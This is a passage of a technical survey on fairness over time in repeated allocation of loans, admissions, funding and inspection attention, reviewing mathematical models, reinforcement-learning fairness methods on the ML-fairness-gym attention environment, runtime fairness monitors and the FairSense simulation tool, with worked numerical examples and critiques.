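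*Learning Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items from Limited Feedback* (2026) considers an allocator that starts out knowing nothing about how much people value the items. It proposes a division, hears about one way the division is unfair, and tries again. One of the paper's standards of fairness is that nobody should prefer another person's share once a single item is removed from it. If the value of a share is the sum of the values of its items, the allocator can reach a fair division with a manageable number of proposals and calculations, whether the items are benefits or burdens. Districts in an inspection program could report unfair divisions in the same way, but only if they knew how much they needed the visits, and a district with undiscovered violations may not know.

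## Mathematical models in which the groups change in response

In the proofs so far, the districts mostly stayed the same while the allocator's records changed. In other researchers' models, an allocation can change people's later needs, skills or circumstances. Many of these models are about loans, jobs and college places, where acceptances are scarce and allocating them changes people's chances of succeeding.

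### How one constraint can narrow or widen a gap

An influential early model comes from Liu and colleagues in 2018. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, largely follow it. Every borrower has a credit score, and people with higher scores are more likely to repay. A score rises by $c_+$ after a repayment and falls by $c_-$ after a default, and people who get no loan keep their score. If the chance of repayment is $p$, a loan changes the score on average by

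$$p\,c_+ - (1-p)\,c_-.$$

Suppose a repayment adds 10 points and earns the lender 1, while a default removes 15 points and costs the lender 4:

| Chance of repaying | Lender's average profit | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.5 | +7.5 |
| 70% | −0.5 | +2.5 |
| 50% | −1.5 | −2.5 |

A lender interested only in profit lends only to people with at least an 80% chance of repaying. If a rule meant to help the group with lower scores makes the lender approve more of its members, loans to people with a 70% chance raise the group's scores, but loans to people with a 50% chance damage its credit. As Jabbari and Wang recount, Liu and colleagues showed that common fairness constraints can leave a group stagnating or widen the gap between groups, and sometimes do worse than profit-seeking.

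Rejection may change people too. In 2020, Zhang, Tu and colleagues, in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, followed the share $q_t$ of a group that is qualified in round $t$:

$$q_{t+1} = (1-q_t)\,g_0 + q_t\,g_1.$$

Here $g_0$ is the chance that an unqualified person becomes qualified by the next round, and $g_1$ is the chance that a qualified person stays qualified. Both depend on how many people the institution accepts. Acceptance may give people resources that help them improve, which Zhang and colleagues call the "leg-up" effect, or it may make them feel they no longer need to try.

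Suppose a person's chance of being qualified next time depends only on their group and the last decision. The institution accepts 60% of group A and 20% of group B without a fairness rule, and 40% of each group with one.

| | A: after acceptance / rejection | B: after acceptance / rejection | Gap without the rule | Gap with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance helps | 80% / 70% | 50% / 30% | 42 points | 36 points |
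| Acceptance reduces effort | 70% / 80% | 30% / 50% | 28 points | 34 points |

Zhang and colleagues prove that this pattern holds when equally qualified members of different groups look alike to the institution but respond differently to its decisions. Requiring equal acceptance rates or equal opportunity narrows the long-run gap if acceptance helps people and widens it if acceptance reduces their effort. The disadvantaged group does not overtake the other in either case.

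The example also illustrates a limit the paper proves. Whatever acceptance policy the institution uses, between 70% and 80% of A will be qualified, and between 30% and 50% of B. These ranges don't overlap, so the groups can't become equal unless the institution changes how people fare after a decision, for example by offering training to those it rejects.

Either constraint can even create a gap between two groups that would otherwise have become equally qualified, if equally qualified people in them tend to have different scores. The theorems compare long-run states and assume that each policy leads to only one such state. In some of the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, the shares kept moving up and down without settling.

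### Treating the cost of fairness as an investment

The borrowers at 70% are a bad deal for the lender today, but lending to them improves their scores. Jabbari and Wang ask whether a lender can recover this early loss. Their fairness rule allows the groups' average scores to differ by at most $\alpha$ after the lender's decisions.

Over one round, the price of fairness has no upper limit. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the lender may have to give up nearly all of its profit, even if the two groups start with almost the same distribution of scores. (Jabbari and Wang define the price as the share of profit lost, so in their terms it approaches 100%.)

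Over many rounds, later profits can make up for the early loss. Each loan to a borrower at 70% loses 0.5 on average, but if that borrower eventually reaches 90%, each later loan earns 0.5, so ten later loans would make up for ten early ones. Jabbari and Wang prove that under a simple investment policy, the average scores move closer together and the lost share of profit becomes small. They describe the early loss as a down payment, provided the allocator can absorb it.

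The proof depends on demanding assumptions. Each success must cut a person's chance of failing by at least two-thirds, and people with the top score must never fail. Everyone the lender might reasonably lend to must also have a very low chance of failing from the start, so the theorem doesn't cover the borrower at 70%. If the chance of failing is at most one in 1,000, a loan can lose money on average only if a default costs more than 999 times what a repayment earns.

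A second theorem allows more failures by having the lender observe several outcomes before each change in score. However, the theorem assumes that lending raises scores on average at every level, which rules out the harm shown in the bottom row of the first table.

The first policy also lends only to people who have succeeded so far, and neither policy lends to people whose scores would be expected to fall. People who don't receive loans keep the same scores. The first theorem therefore guarantees that the gap shrinks but not that it disappears, and the price is low only if $\alpha$ is large enough to allow for these people.

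In a simulation of a million artificial borrowers, Jabbari and Wang found that an investment policy produced a smaller gap and more total profit than three alternatives, although one of the proof's assumptions didn't hold. Rateike and colleagues' simulations were less encouraging. The policy that maximized immediate profit also earned the most in the long run, under every rule they tried for how the groups change. Their long-term fair policy was much fairer and still profitable, while policies that imposed fairness from round to round lost money. So even an allocator that values long-run profit may have to give up some of it for fairness.

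Jabbari and Wang also set no limit on how many people the lender can accept, though they acknowledge that many applications have one. A lender with enough capital can accept the borrowers at 70% as well as those at 90%. An agency with ten inspectors can invest in one district only by taking visits away from another, so its early loss includes the violations it would have found there. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove bounds for limited resources, but only for a single allocation that has no effect on later needs.

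### Funding communities that get different results from money

A fixed budget is central to the model in Simonetto and Notarnicola (2022), *Achievement and Fragility of Long-term Equitability*. Every year an agency divides money among communities, whose conditions change in response. In the simplest version, a community's condition $x_t$ follows

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + b\,u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is its funding, $a$ is the share of its present condition that lasts into the next year, and $b$ is the improvement it gets from each unit of money. If $a$ is below 1 and funding is constant at $u$, the condition settles at $\frac{b}{1-a}\,u$.

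Suppose the agency has 12 units a year for two communities. In both, half of each year's condition carries over to the next, but $b$ is 1 in the first and 0.5 in the second, perhaps because the second has fewer trained nurses. If each community gets six units, their conditions settle at 12 and 6. If the first gets four and the second eight, both settle at 8. The agency can therefore achieve long-term equality, but the total falls from 18 to 16. With equal funding, doubling the budget would widen the gap from 6 to 12.

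An agency may care about both kinds of equality. Simonetto and Notarnicola represent this by minimizing a sum, which for two communities amounts to

$$\varrho\,(u_1-u_2)^2 + (x_1-x_2)^2,$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the long-run conditions and $\varrho$ is the weight on equal funding. They also require the agency to spend its whole budget in their main example, because otherwise it could make everyone equal by funding nobody.

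They tried this on two partly invented cases based on real data, one about health funding for nine African countries and the other about health and education funding for 25 communities in Malawi. In the Malawi example, a weight of 0.2 was enough to make outcomes more unequal after ten years than at the start. Some compromises made both funding and outcomes less equal. In the nine-country example, average life expectancy was almost the same for every weight, so equal funding widened the differences between countries without raising the average.

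Simonetto and Notarnicola conclude that long-term equality is fragile, but this result comes from numerical examples. Their formula adds squared amounts of money to squared outcomes, so whether a weight of 0.2 is small depends on the units. In the example with two communities, a weight of 0.2 leaves a gap of about 0.5. If the agency counts the same money in units one-tenth as large, the same weight leaves a gap of 5.4, nearly as much as equal funding does. The two goals do conflict, but how quickly equality disappears depends partly on the units used for money.

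The agency doesn't need to know $a$ and $b$ exactly. It can start from an estimate and adjust the funding each year as communities report their outcomes. In the simulations, this worked better than a fixed plan when the estimates were poor.

The result depends on communities differing permanently in what they get from money. If funding could also raise $b$, for instance by training nurses, equal funding and equal outcomes would eventually be compatible. Simonetto and Notarnicola therefore argue that subsidies alone are not enough and agencies also need to change how communities turn money into results.

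### Helping early or waiting for better data

An allocator with a limited budget also has to decide whom to help first. *Policy Design in Long-Run Welfare Dynamics* (2025) compares giving each unit of help to the person who is worst off with giving it to the person who would gain the most immediately. In the model, people's welfare tends to decay at random, and help can prevent this. Helping the worst-off does less good in the short run but, under certain assumptions about the decay, produces higher average welfare in the long run.

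Both policies require knowing how people are doing, and learning this takes time. Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions*, study what happens to people in the meantime. In every round, each person has a fixed chance of failing, such as by dropping out of school or being evicted, and anyone who fails leaves for good. The allocator also observes each round whether each remaining person gives a new warning signal.

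Suppose there are 1,000 people and six rounds. In each round, 100 of the people have a 50% chance of failing and the other 900 have a 5% chance. The allocator can protect 100 people permanently. It could act at once and choose at random, or wait until it knows everyone's risk:

| When the allocator acts | What it knows | Failures prevented, on average |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Nothing | 34 |
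| After one round | Everyone's risk | 60 |
| After three rounds | Everyone's risk | 23 |

Waiting one round is worthwhile here if it reveals everything. After three rounds, only about 12 of the 100 high-risk people are left, and even choosing with perfect knowledge prevents fewer failures than choosing at random on the first day would have.

Waiting can also make it harder to rank the people who remain. More signals help the allocator tell any two people apart, but the people at highest risk, who were the easiest to recognize, leave first. Shirali and colleagues show that the ranking is more likely to get worse when risks are high or very unequal. The allocator can also misjudge whole groups because of these departures. In the example, the average risk of those still present falls from 9.5% to 5.7% in three rounds, although nobody has become safer.

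For help that always works, Shirali and colleagues prove that further waiting can't improve the result after round

$$t^* = \frac{T}{2} + \left(\frac{G}{4}+\frac{\gamma+\gamma^{-1}}{4}+1\right)\left((\gamma+1)\ln\frac{N}{B}+1\right).$$

There are $T$ rounds, $N$ people and $B$ units. $G$ is smaller when risks are more unequal, and $\gamma > 1$ measures how readily warning signs appear. More inequality or a larger budget therefore favors acting earlier. With a large budget, the allocator can help most high-risk people even if its ranking is poor.

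Shirali and colleagues take the formula to mean that an allocator rarely needs to wait past the halfway point. This is true only for long programs, because the second term can be large. If the budget covers a tenth of the people, the term is at least 8.4 rounds, so the formula doesn't rule out any waiting time unless the program lasts at least 17 rounds. For shorter programs, the better evidence is their calculation of the best spending plan for students simulated from US dropout records. The best plan also spent earlier as the budget grew from covering 5% of the students to covering 20%.

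The case for acting early is strongest when failure is permanent. A restaurant with a dirty kitchen usually stays open, so an inspector who comes a month later can still find the violation, but a tenant who has been evicted can't benefit from next month's rent support.

### Gaps that open between identical groups

Most of these models start with groups that differ, but *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) starts with two identical groups that compete for a fixed number of places, such as places at a college. In every generation, each person is either qualified or unqualified. The college admits qualified people first and treats the groups alike. People it admits are qualified in the next generation with probability $p$. Unqualified people it rejects stay unqualified, and qualified people it rejects usually become unqualified.

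Chance can make the groups' shares of qualified people differ, especially if the groups are small. With ten people in each group and places for 10% of everyone, nearly all the qualified people may at some point belong to one group. Pokharel and colleagues prove that such gaps eventually close on average, and that in the long run each group has the same share of qualified people, $\alpha p$, where $\alpha$ is now the number of places divided by the total population. If there are places for 30% of people and $p = 0.9$, that share is 27%.

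A more effective college makes a gap last longer because the group that is ahead keeps more of its lead. Once the total number of qualified people has settled, a gap halves in about five generations if $p$ is 0.9 and in about 48 if $p$ is 0.99.

The outcome changes if being ahead brings even a small additional benefit. Suppose that rejected people in the leading group have an extra chance $\varepsilon$ of becoming qualified, perhaps because they know more successful people who can help them. Any gap that arises by chance then becomes permanent. With the same 30% of places, $p = 0.9$ and an $\varepsilon$ of only 3 percentage points, the leading group settles at 35% qualified and the other at 20% (in the version where rejected people always lose their qualification). The trailing group disappears from the college entirely if

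$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{2\alpha(1-p)}{1-2\alpha}.$$

This threshold is 15 percentage points when there are places for 30% of people, but only 2.5 points when there are places for 10%, so a small advantage is much more dangerous when places are scarce. The college is fair in every generation because it admits equally qualified people from both groups at the same rate, so an allocator that checks only its own decisions would find nothing wrong.

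### Beliefs that come true because attention is limited

A gap between identical groups can also begin with a belief. Echenique and Li (2022), in *Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination*, model an employer who will promote one of two workers, Michael or Wendy, each standing for a group. Each worker chooses whether to make an effort, which in their example raises the chance of being productive from 60% to 80%. The employer can't see effort and pays for information about productivity, paying more for more precise information.

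Suppose the employer believes that only Michael makes an effort. Promoting him is then the safer choice, and the employer saves attention by mainly checking whether Wendy is clearly better:

| Who is more productive | How often this happens | Chance that Michael gets the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Michael | 32% | 98% |
| Neither | 56% | 74% |
| Wendy | 12% | 9% |

The employer rarely overlooks Wendy when she is more productive than Michael, but usually promotes Michael when the two are equally productive, so Wendy gains less from effort. Effort raises her chance of promotion by about 6.5 percentage points, compared with 9.8 for Michael. (Echenique and Li print 8.1 for Wendy, which appears to be a slip, since their formula gives the lower figure.) If effort is worthwhile only when it adds at least 7 points, Michael makes the effort and Wendy doesn't, as the employer expected.

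Unlike the records in the runaway urn, which gave a false picture of the districts, the employer's belief about Wendy is correct, so more accurate data about her current productivity would only confirm it. Yet the same costs also allow another stable outcome, in which both workers make an effort and the employer treats them alike. In this example the employer would earn more that way, but no one has a reason to change first.

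When attending to workers is harder, the employer may prefer the unequal outcome, because impartial checking is then too imprecise to give either worker a reason to try, while favoring Michael at least motivates him. Echenique and Li prove that the unequal outcome exists only when attention is neither too easy nor too hard, so making attention somewhat easier can create discrimination as well as end it. They suggest this may help explain the mixed results of training programs that ask managers to slow down and evaluate people more carefully.

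A quota that gives both workers the same overall chance of promotion removes the unequal outcome without creating another. But if attention is very scarce, both workers still choose not to make an effort.

The model covers a single decision, so it shows which beliefs can sustain themselves but not how an employer comes to hold them. It also requires the workers to compete for one promotion. If the employer could reward each worker separately, favoring one of two identical workers would generally not be the most profitable choice. Inspectors with a fixed number of visits are in a similar position. Restaurant owners who expect few visits have less reason to keep their kitchens clean, so an inspector who expects those kitchens to be dirty will be right.

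### What decides the direction

Much of the difference between these models comes down to how a gap carries over from one round to the next. If $D_t$ is the gap in incident rates between two districts, a simple approximation is

$$D_{t+1} = k\,D_t + d.$$

$k$ is the share of the gap that carries over to the next round, including the effect of the allocation, and $d$ is the amount that lasting differences between the districts add to the gap each round.

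Suppose that when the two districts get the same number of visits, 95% of the gap in violations between them carries over to the next round. If the allocator sends extra visits to the worse district in proportion to the gap, and these remove another 10% of it, $k$ is 0.85 and the gap halves in about four rounds. If the extra visits go to the better district instead, with an effect of the same size, $k$ is 1.05 and the gap doubles in about 14 rounds. If visits make conditions worse, as heavy fines can, the two results swap, so whether visits help matters as much as who gets them.

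When $k$ is below 1 and $d$ is constant, the gap settles at $d/(1-k)$ regardless of its initial size. With equal funding for the two communities, $k$ is 0.5 and $d$ is 3, so the gap settles at 6. An allocator can compensate for such a difference with unequal funding, but the gap returns once funding is equal again. In the college model, $d$ is zero until one group takes the lead and then favors that group, so early luck decides which group stays ahead. In the employer model, $d$ depends on what each side expects of the other, so a temporary quota could matter if it changed those expectations.

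Under a fixed budget, extra help for one group means less for another, so the gap between them depends on how both respond. If people who fail leave the data, the measured gap can shrink while the harm grows. An allocator would need to measure how the groups respond before relying on any of the models. Zhang and colleagues warn that these responses can be extremely hard to measure, and that a small error in measuring them can sometimes reverse the conclusion.

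## Simulations with artificial groups

The proofs about learning assumed fixed groups, and most models of changing groups left out incomplete counts. To study changing groups and incomplete counts together, researchers program an artificial world and run it for many rounds.

### The attention allocation environment

Many of these experiments use the same small artificial world, or *environment*, which D'Amour and colleagues at Google introduced in 2020. It is part of ML-fairness-gym, the software that produced the lending example in which equal rates in every round gave unequal totals. According to the software's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the environment reproduces and generalizes the models of Ensign and colleagues and of Elzayn and colleagues.

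The environment has $K$ sites, each standing for one group, and $N$ units of attention. A round has three steps:

1. The allocator divides the units, giving $a_k$ of them to site $k$.
2. Each site has a random number of incidents, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean $r_k$, and the units find them under precise discovery.
3. The incident rates change. The rate at a site with no units rises by $d$, and the rate at a site with $a_k$ units falls by $d \times a_k$, though never below zero.

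The number $d$ determines how strongly the sites respond. If $d$ is 0.1, a site's average of two incidents a round drops to 1.7 after a round with three units and rises to 2.1 after a round with none. If $d$ is zero, the sites never change, and this is the environment in which Elzayn and colleagues proved their results for Poisson counts.

In this simulated world, attention always lowers a site's rate, even when it finds nothing, and the sixth unit at a site lowers the rate as much as the first. Neglect does the same damage every round, with no upper limit.

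A *greedy* rule estimates each site's incident rate and assigns each unit to the site where it seems most likely to find an incident. Yu and colleagues report that, of the rules D'Amour and colleagues compared in the original experiments, this one found the most incidents and was also the fairest. It therefore became the usual baseline for later methods.

### From five sites to ten

Yu and colleagues gave the allocator six units and set $d$ to 0.1. They first ran the environment with five sites and then made it harder by using ten. They measured unfairness as the largest difference between any two sites in

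$$\frac{\text{incidents found so far}}{\text{incidents that occurred so far} + 1}.$$

This is a cumulative measure, and the 1 prevents division by zero at a site that has had no incidents yet.

With five sites, the greedy rule put all its units on one site at a time. The rate fell there and rose at the other four until the rule moved the units to another site, so the rates kept going up and down. Because every site got a turn, the greedy rule had the smallest gap by the end of the run, but the learned policies were more consistently fair during it.

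With ten sites, the greedy rule's average incident rate climbed out of control. Simple arithmetic explains why. As long as no site has reached zero, the six units together lower the total of all the rates by 0.6 per round, wherever they go, and each unattended site adds 0.1. The change in the total is therefore

$$0.1 \times (\text{unattended sites} - 6).$$

| Sites that get at least one unit | Change in total rate, 5 sites | Change in total rate, 10 sites |
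|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| 3 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| 6 | not possible | −0.2 |

With five sites, every division of the six units lowers the total number of incidents, so even a poor rule does no lasting damage. With ten sites, putting all six units at one site raises the total by 0.3 per round. If each site starts with an average of one incident, the total grows from 10 to 70 in 200 rounds, and six units can then find less than 9% of the incidents.

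An allocator that spreads its units out can still manage ten sites. If it sends one unit to each of six sites and rotates, the average rate per site falls by 0.02 per round, so removing an average of one incident per site takes about 50 rounds. With only five sites in total, it takes about eight rounds. The limit is 12 sites, where even the widest spread can't lower the total rate.

The collapse is therefore evidence against concentrating units at one site, but not against sending each unit where it will find the most. If ten sites each average one incident, the first unit at a site has a 63% chance of finding something and the second only 26%. A rule that accounts for the units it has already placed, like the one from Ganchev and colleagues, would send one unit to each of six sites, and the total would fall. Judging by the behavior Yu and colleagues describe, their greedy rule didn't do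 this.

The greedy rule remained fairer than two of the three new learned policies even as its performance collapsed. A likely reason is that it was failing at every site. When six units face 70 incidents and the sites take turns, every site's cumulative discovery rate is low, so the differences between them are small. A gap in discovery rates can shrink because service to every group is getting worse, and an allocator that tracks only the gap would not detect this.

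### A reward that depends on having incidents

The reward in these experiments is again the number of incidents found minus a quarter of the number missed. A round with no incidents scores zero. This creates an odd incentive when attention prevents incidents, because preventing them all can score lower than letting some happen and finding them.

The effect appeared with five sites. One policy, trained with *constrained policy optimization* (CPO), pushed the incident rates to zero early in the run. Yu and colleagues give this as the reason it performed badly, but a health department would consider a policy that eliminated food-safety violations a success.

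An allocator can earn more by keeping some incidents going. Suppose it stations four of its six inspectors at a site with no violations, where they find nothing. It sends the other two to two of the remaining four sites, and switches to the other two in the next round. Each of these four sites rises by 0.1 in one round and falls by 0.1 in the next, so its rate can stay near 0.9 forever. About 3.6 incidents occur per round, and the inspectors find 1.2 of them. The reward is about

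$$1.2 - 0.25 \times 2.4 = 0.6$$

per round, which is better than the zero for a city with no violations.

This example doesn't prove that the other learned policies behaved this way, but Yu and colleagues report that those policies kept the rates within a range they could control, and treat this as a strength. If the reward only subtracted missed incidents, a round with no incidents would get the best possible score, and the incentive to preserve incidents would disappear.

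### How training can include fairness

The three new policies use *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. After a batch of simulated rounds, the program compares each action's result with the average result it predicts for that situation. The difference is the action's *advantage*. The program then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely, but limits how much the policy can change at once so that one unusual batch doesn't undo earlier learning.

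A researcher can bring fairness into this process in several places:

- G-PPO ignores fairness and maximizes the reward.
- R-PPO subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the gap between sites exceeds a tolerance $\omega$.
- A-PPO leaves the reward alone and adjusts the advantage.
- CPO treats the reward and the fairness limit as separate goals during training.

A-PPO replaces the advantage $\hat A$ with

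$$\beta_0 \hat A + \beta_1 \min(0,\ \omega - \Delta_t) + \beta_2 \min(0,\ \Delta_t - \Delta_{t+1}),$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the gap before the action and $\Delta_{t+1}$ is the gap after it. The last term applies only when $\Delta_t$ is above the tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 5 percentage points and an action widens the gap from 20 points to 22. The second term is then −0.15 and the third is −0.02, before weighting. If the action had narrowed the gap to 18 points, the second term would be the same and the third would be zero. Yu and colleagues take this design from control theory, where engineers use similar conditions to make sure that an error keeps shrinking.

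The formula's second term depends only on the gap before the action, so it lowers the advantage of every action equally. In basic methods of this kind, such a shift cancels out on average and doesn't affect which action the program comes to prefer. PPO's limit on changes makes this cancellation inexact, but the third term probably still provides most of the useful guidance.

Yu and colleagues designed A-PPO to avoid weighing fairness against incidents in the reward, but researchers still have to choose a tolerance and three weights. In the attention experiments, the weights were 0.05 for the original advantage and 0.32 and 0.63 for the two fairness terms.

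With five sites, A-PPO and R-PPO did about equally well, the greedy rule was the fairest, and G-PPO was the least fair. With ten sites, A-PPO scored higher than R-PPO and was also fairer, while the greedy rule was fairer than both R-PPO and G-PPO. CPO did about as well as A-PPO with ten sites but took two to three times as long to train. Yu and colleagues conclude that the policies found by reinforcement learning clearly outperform the greedy rule in both reward and fairness, but their fairness results are more mixed.

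Yu and colleagues explain that G-PPO scored lower than the other two because their evaluation included a fairness term. So when a fairness-trained policy scores higher than one trained only to find incidents, it may have found more incidents or just lost fewer points for unfairness.

The same researchers tested their methods on two other problems. In a lending simulation, A-PPO earned more than a bank that equalized approval rates among creditworthy applicants, even though that bank knew every group's credit scores and chances of repayment exactly. Most of the fairness-trained policies also earned more than those that ignored fairness, apparently because they made more loans. CPO was among the fairest but made no profit.

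The other problem was a simulated epidemic in a small social network, with one dose of vaccine per round for 20 rounds. The fairness measure compared the number of doses with the number of new infections in two communities. A-PPO and R-PPO were the fairest and scored highest, with almost no difference between them. The ten-site attention problem was therefore the only one where adjusting the advantage was clearly better than penalizing the reward.

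### Why another experiment ranked the methods differently

A-PPO did much worse when Hu and colleagues later tested it in the same kind of attention environment. It was the best method on their measure of short-term fairness but among the worst on long-term fairness and reward. The two experiments measured different things, so their results don't contradict each other.

Yu and colleagues compare cumulative discovery rates, while Hu and colleagues compare the sites' recent shares of the units (short-term fairness) and their incident rates (long-term fairness). Gohar and colleagues warn that researchers often use terms such as temporal, sequential and dynamic fairness interchangeably, although the terms refer to different aspects of fairness over time.

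An example shows how far apart the three measures can be. Suppose eight incidents occur at site A and four at site B, which are also their average rates. The allocator has six units, and $d$ is 0.1:

| Units to A and B | Share of incidents found | Gap in incident rates next round |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 38% and 75% | 4.0 |
| 4 and 2 | 50% and 50% | 3.8 |
| 6 and 0 | 75% and 0% | 3.3 |

The first division equalizes units, the second equalizes discovery rates, and the third narrows the gap in incident rates fastest. A policy trained for any one of these goals would look unfair by at least one of the other measures.

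Giving sites equal units can even widen the gap between their incident rates. Hu and colleagues allow neglected sites to get worse at different speeds. Suppose the incident rate rises by 0.3 at site A and 0.1 at site B in a round without attention, while one unit lowers either rate by 0.1. If each site gets one unit every other round, B's rate doesn't change overall, but A's rises by 0.2 every two rounds. After 100 rounds, A has ten more incidents per round than before. To hold A's rate steady, the allocator would have to send a unit there in three rounds out of four. This may explain why a policy that divided units almost equally led to unequal incident rates and a low reward, since the incidents at a site like A soon outnumber the units there.

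Hu and colleagues' proposed method, F-PPO, handles the two kinds of fairness separately. For short-term fairness, it edits the program's decisions before carrying them out. The program gives each site a probability and assigns units accordingly. F-PPO then moves a unit from one site to another if this would make the recent shares more equal and the sites' probabilities differ by less than 8 percentage points. For example, it can move a unit to a site with a probability of 10% from one with 15%, but not from one with 30%. This restriction limits how much reward is lost, but it also means that the edits can't guarantee short-term fairness.

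To improve long-term fairness, F-PPO adjusts the advantage. If the allocation is fair in the short term, it raises the advantage of actions that bring the incident rates closer together. If the allocation is unfair in the short term, it lowers the advantage of actions that push the rates apart. When short-term and long-term fairness conflict, it leaves the advantage unchanged. In the attention problem, F-PPO had the best long-term fairness, earned a high reward and divided the units roughly equally. When Hu and colleagues removed the editing step, the adjustment alone did not keep the division equal.

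Some details make the comparison with A-PPO hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues don't state how many sites and units they used, or which measure of fairness they trained A-PPO on. They also list CPO as a human-designed rule for finding the most incidents, whereas Yu and colleagues train it by reinforcement learning. F-PPO's input includes the true number of incidents at every site, so the experiment leaves out the problem of censored counts.

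The vaccine experiments produced a similar reversal. Yu and colleagues report that A-PPO scored higher than a rule that vaccinates the best-connected people first. In Hu and colleagues' tests, a similar rule, which vaccinates the people with the most infected neighbors, kept the most people healthy, and A-PPO kept the fewest. The two rules differ slightly, and so do the scores. Hu and colleagues count only the share of people who are not infected, whereas the earlier scores appear to include a penalty for unfairness. A health official who wants to know how many extra infections a fairness rule would cause needs infections and unfairness reported separately.

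Srinivasan describes the same difficulty in lending. A simulated bank that equalized approval rates among creditworthy applicants gave the disadvantaged group many more loans than a profit-maximizing bank did, but the gap between the groups' credit scores also widened.

### Monitoring fairness while a system runs

These training methods rely on their simulation behaving like the real world, which it may not do. In *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023) propose checking a system after deployment with a separate program called a *monitor*. After every round, the monitor calculates a range that probably contains the current gap between two groups. It works without information about how the allocator makes decisions, so an independent watchdog could run it.

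The main problem is that the incident rates keep changing. An average of past counts mixes old rates with new ones, and the latest count alone is too noisy. Henzinger and colleagues solve this by assuming that the monitor knows how attention changes the rates, even though it doesn't know the rates themselves. If $x_s$ is the count in round $s$, and $D_s$ is the total change in the rate between the start and round $s$, the estimate of the current rate is

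$$\hat r_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t}(x_s - D_s) + D_t.$$

Suppose a site has 5, 3, 4 and 2 incidents in four rounds, and the monitor knows that visits lowered the rate by 0.5 after each round. Adding back the reductions gives 5, 3.5, 5 and 3.5. Their average, 4.25, is the estimated rate at the start. The rate has since fallen by 1.5, so the current estimate is 2.75. A simple average of the four counts would give 3.5.

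The monitor then converts the incident rate into a discovery rate. Henzinger and colleagues add one incident to each site's Poisson count in every round, so the share of incidents found is always defined. If two sites get two units each and their counts average 2 and 4 before the extra incident, the expected discovery rates are 73% and 47%, a gap of 26 percentage points.

How useful this is depends on the number of rounds. If the rates can't exceed 10 and the monitor has to be right about the gap 95% of the time, its estimate of each rate is accurate to within about 1.3 after 100 rounds. For the site with an average of 4 and two units, the discovery rate could then be anywhere from 37% to 62%. After 1,000 rounds, the range narrows to between 44% and 52%. Those 1,000 rounds would take almost three years for an agency that allocates inspectors daily, but less than a day for a content platform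 that allocates moderators every minute.

The 95% applies to each round separately. Over 1,000 rounds, the true gap could lie outside the range about 50 times on average, so a single alarm doesn't prove unfairness. The monitor also measures only the gap in the current round, so two sites sharing one inspector on alternate days would set off an alarm every day.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on the attention environment with three allocators: one that ignored the incident rates, a greedy one, and a greedy one with a fairness limit. They used five sites with six units and ten sites with ten units. The ranges followed the true gaps in every test, and each update took about 28 millionths of a second. But the rates changed very slowly, with the largest value of $d$ at 0.0025, 40 times smaller than the value Yu and colleagues used. The method stops working when a rate reaches zero,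 because the monitor assumes that further visits will keep lowering it. At a site that starts at a rate of 2 and always gets one unit, this happens after 800 rounds if $d$ is 0.0025, but after only 20 if it is 0.1.

A greater obstacle is that the monitor needs data on every incident, including those that the allocator missed, and an exact model of how attention affects the sites. The data might be complete enough for emergency calls, if people report nearly every emergency, but they can't be for hidden food-safety violations. An exact model is rarely available in any setting. Henzinger and colleagues list incomplete observations and unknown changes among the problems for future work.

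### Testing many possible worlds

If nobody knows how the groups respond, researchers can simulate many possible responses and see which differences matter. *FairSense* does this automatically. The user lists the design choices, such as the prediction model, and the unknown facts about the world. The tool simulates each combination repeatedly until the average result is stable. It then uses regression to estimate how much each setting contributes to the growth in unfairness.

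One of its case studies concerns predictive policing. A model predicts where crime will occur, and the police concentrate on the 50 map cells with the highest predictions. Only the crimes they discover enter the records that the model uses next. Three values are unknown: the share of crimes discovered in these hotspots (between 80% and 100%), the share discovered elsewhere (between 20% and 50%), and how far a hotspot's effect extends into neighboring cells. The tool simulated all 105 combinations, which took almost five days of computing.

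On average, the measure of unequal policing between districts rose from 0.7% to 21.5% over a simulation. A higher discovery rate outside the hotspots reduced the unfairness, and this rate accounted for 69% of the variation in how much the measure rose. A higher discovery rate inside the hotspots increased the unfairness, but that rate accounted for 5% of the variation. The reach of a hotspot hardly mattered.

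This fits the earlier proofs about discovered incidents. Suppose two areas each have ten crimes, and the police discover nine in the hotspot. If they discover two in the other area, the records make the hotspot look 4.5 times as bad, but if they discover five, it looks 1.8 times as bad. *FairSense* concludes that sending some officers outside the predicted hotspots may improve long-term fairness. In the policing case, however, police discovered fewer crimes under the fairest settings, and the last small improvement in fairness meant many fewer discoveries.

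The 69% depends partly on which values the researchers tried. The highest discovery rate outside the hotspots was 2.5 times the lowest, but inside them only 1.25 times. A setting that varies more will usually account for more of the variation in the results. If the police already knew that they discovered between 30% and 35% of crimes outside the hotspots, the discovery rate there would probably look much less important.

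One choice also accounted for most of the variation in each of the other two case studies. In lending, the bank's choice between maximizing profit and equalizing approval rates among creditworthy applicants accounted for 77%. In a system that scores patients' risk of opioid addiction, the choice between two types of prediction model accounted for 97%. Knowing this can save designers effort, because most of the settings they might argue about made little difference to long-term fairness in the simulations.

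*FairSense* checks its simulations against earlier mathematical models rather than real outcomes. A real-world check would require running a policing or lending system under every combination of settings, including harmful ones, which the paper calls ethically questionable. The simulation results agree with the earlier models, which suggests that the software works correctly, but this is weak evidence about actual police forces because the simulation and the model by Ensign and colleagues both assume that crime records depend on what police discover and that patrols don't change the amount of crime.

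### What a toy environment can show

*Environments*, the guide to the software's simulations, including the attention environment, calls them "stylized toy examples" and warns that good results in them can't certify that a system will perform well in the real world. ML-fairness-gym advises using them alongside real data and field tests, not as a replacement. It also cautions users against taking the application behind each simulation, such as lending, too seriously.

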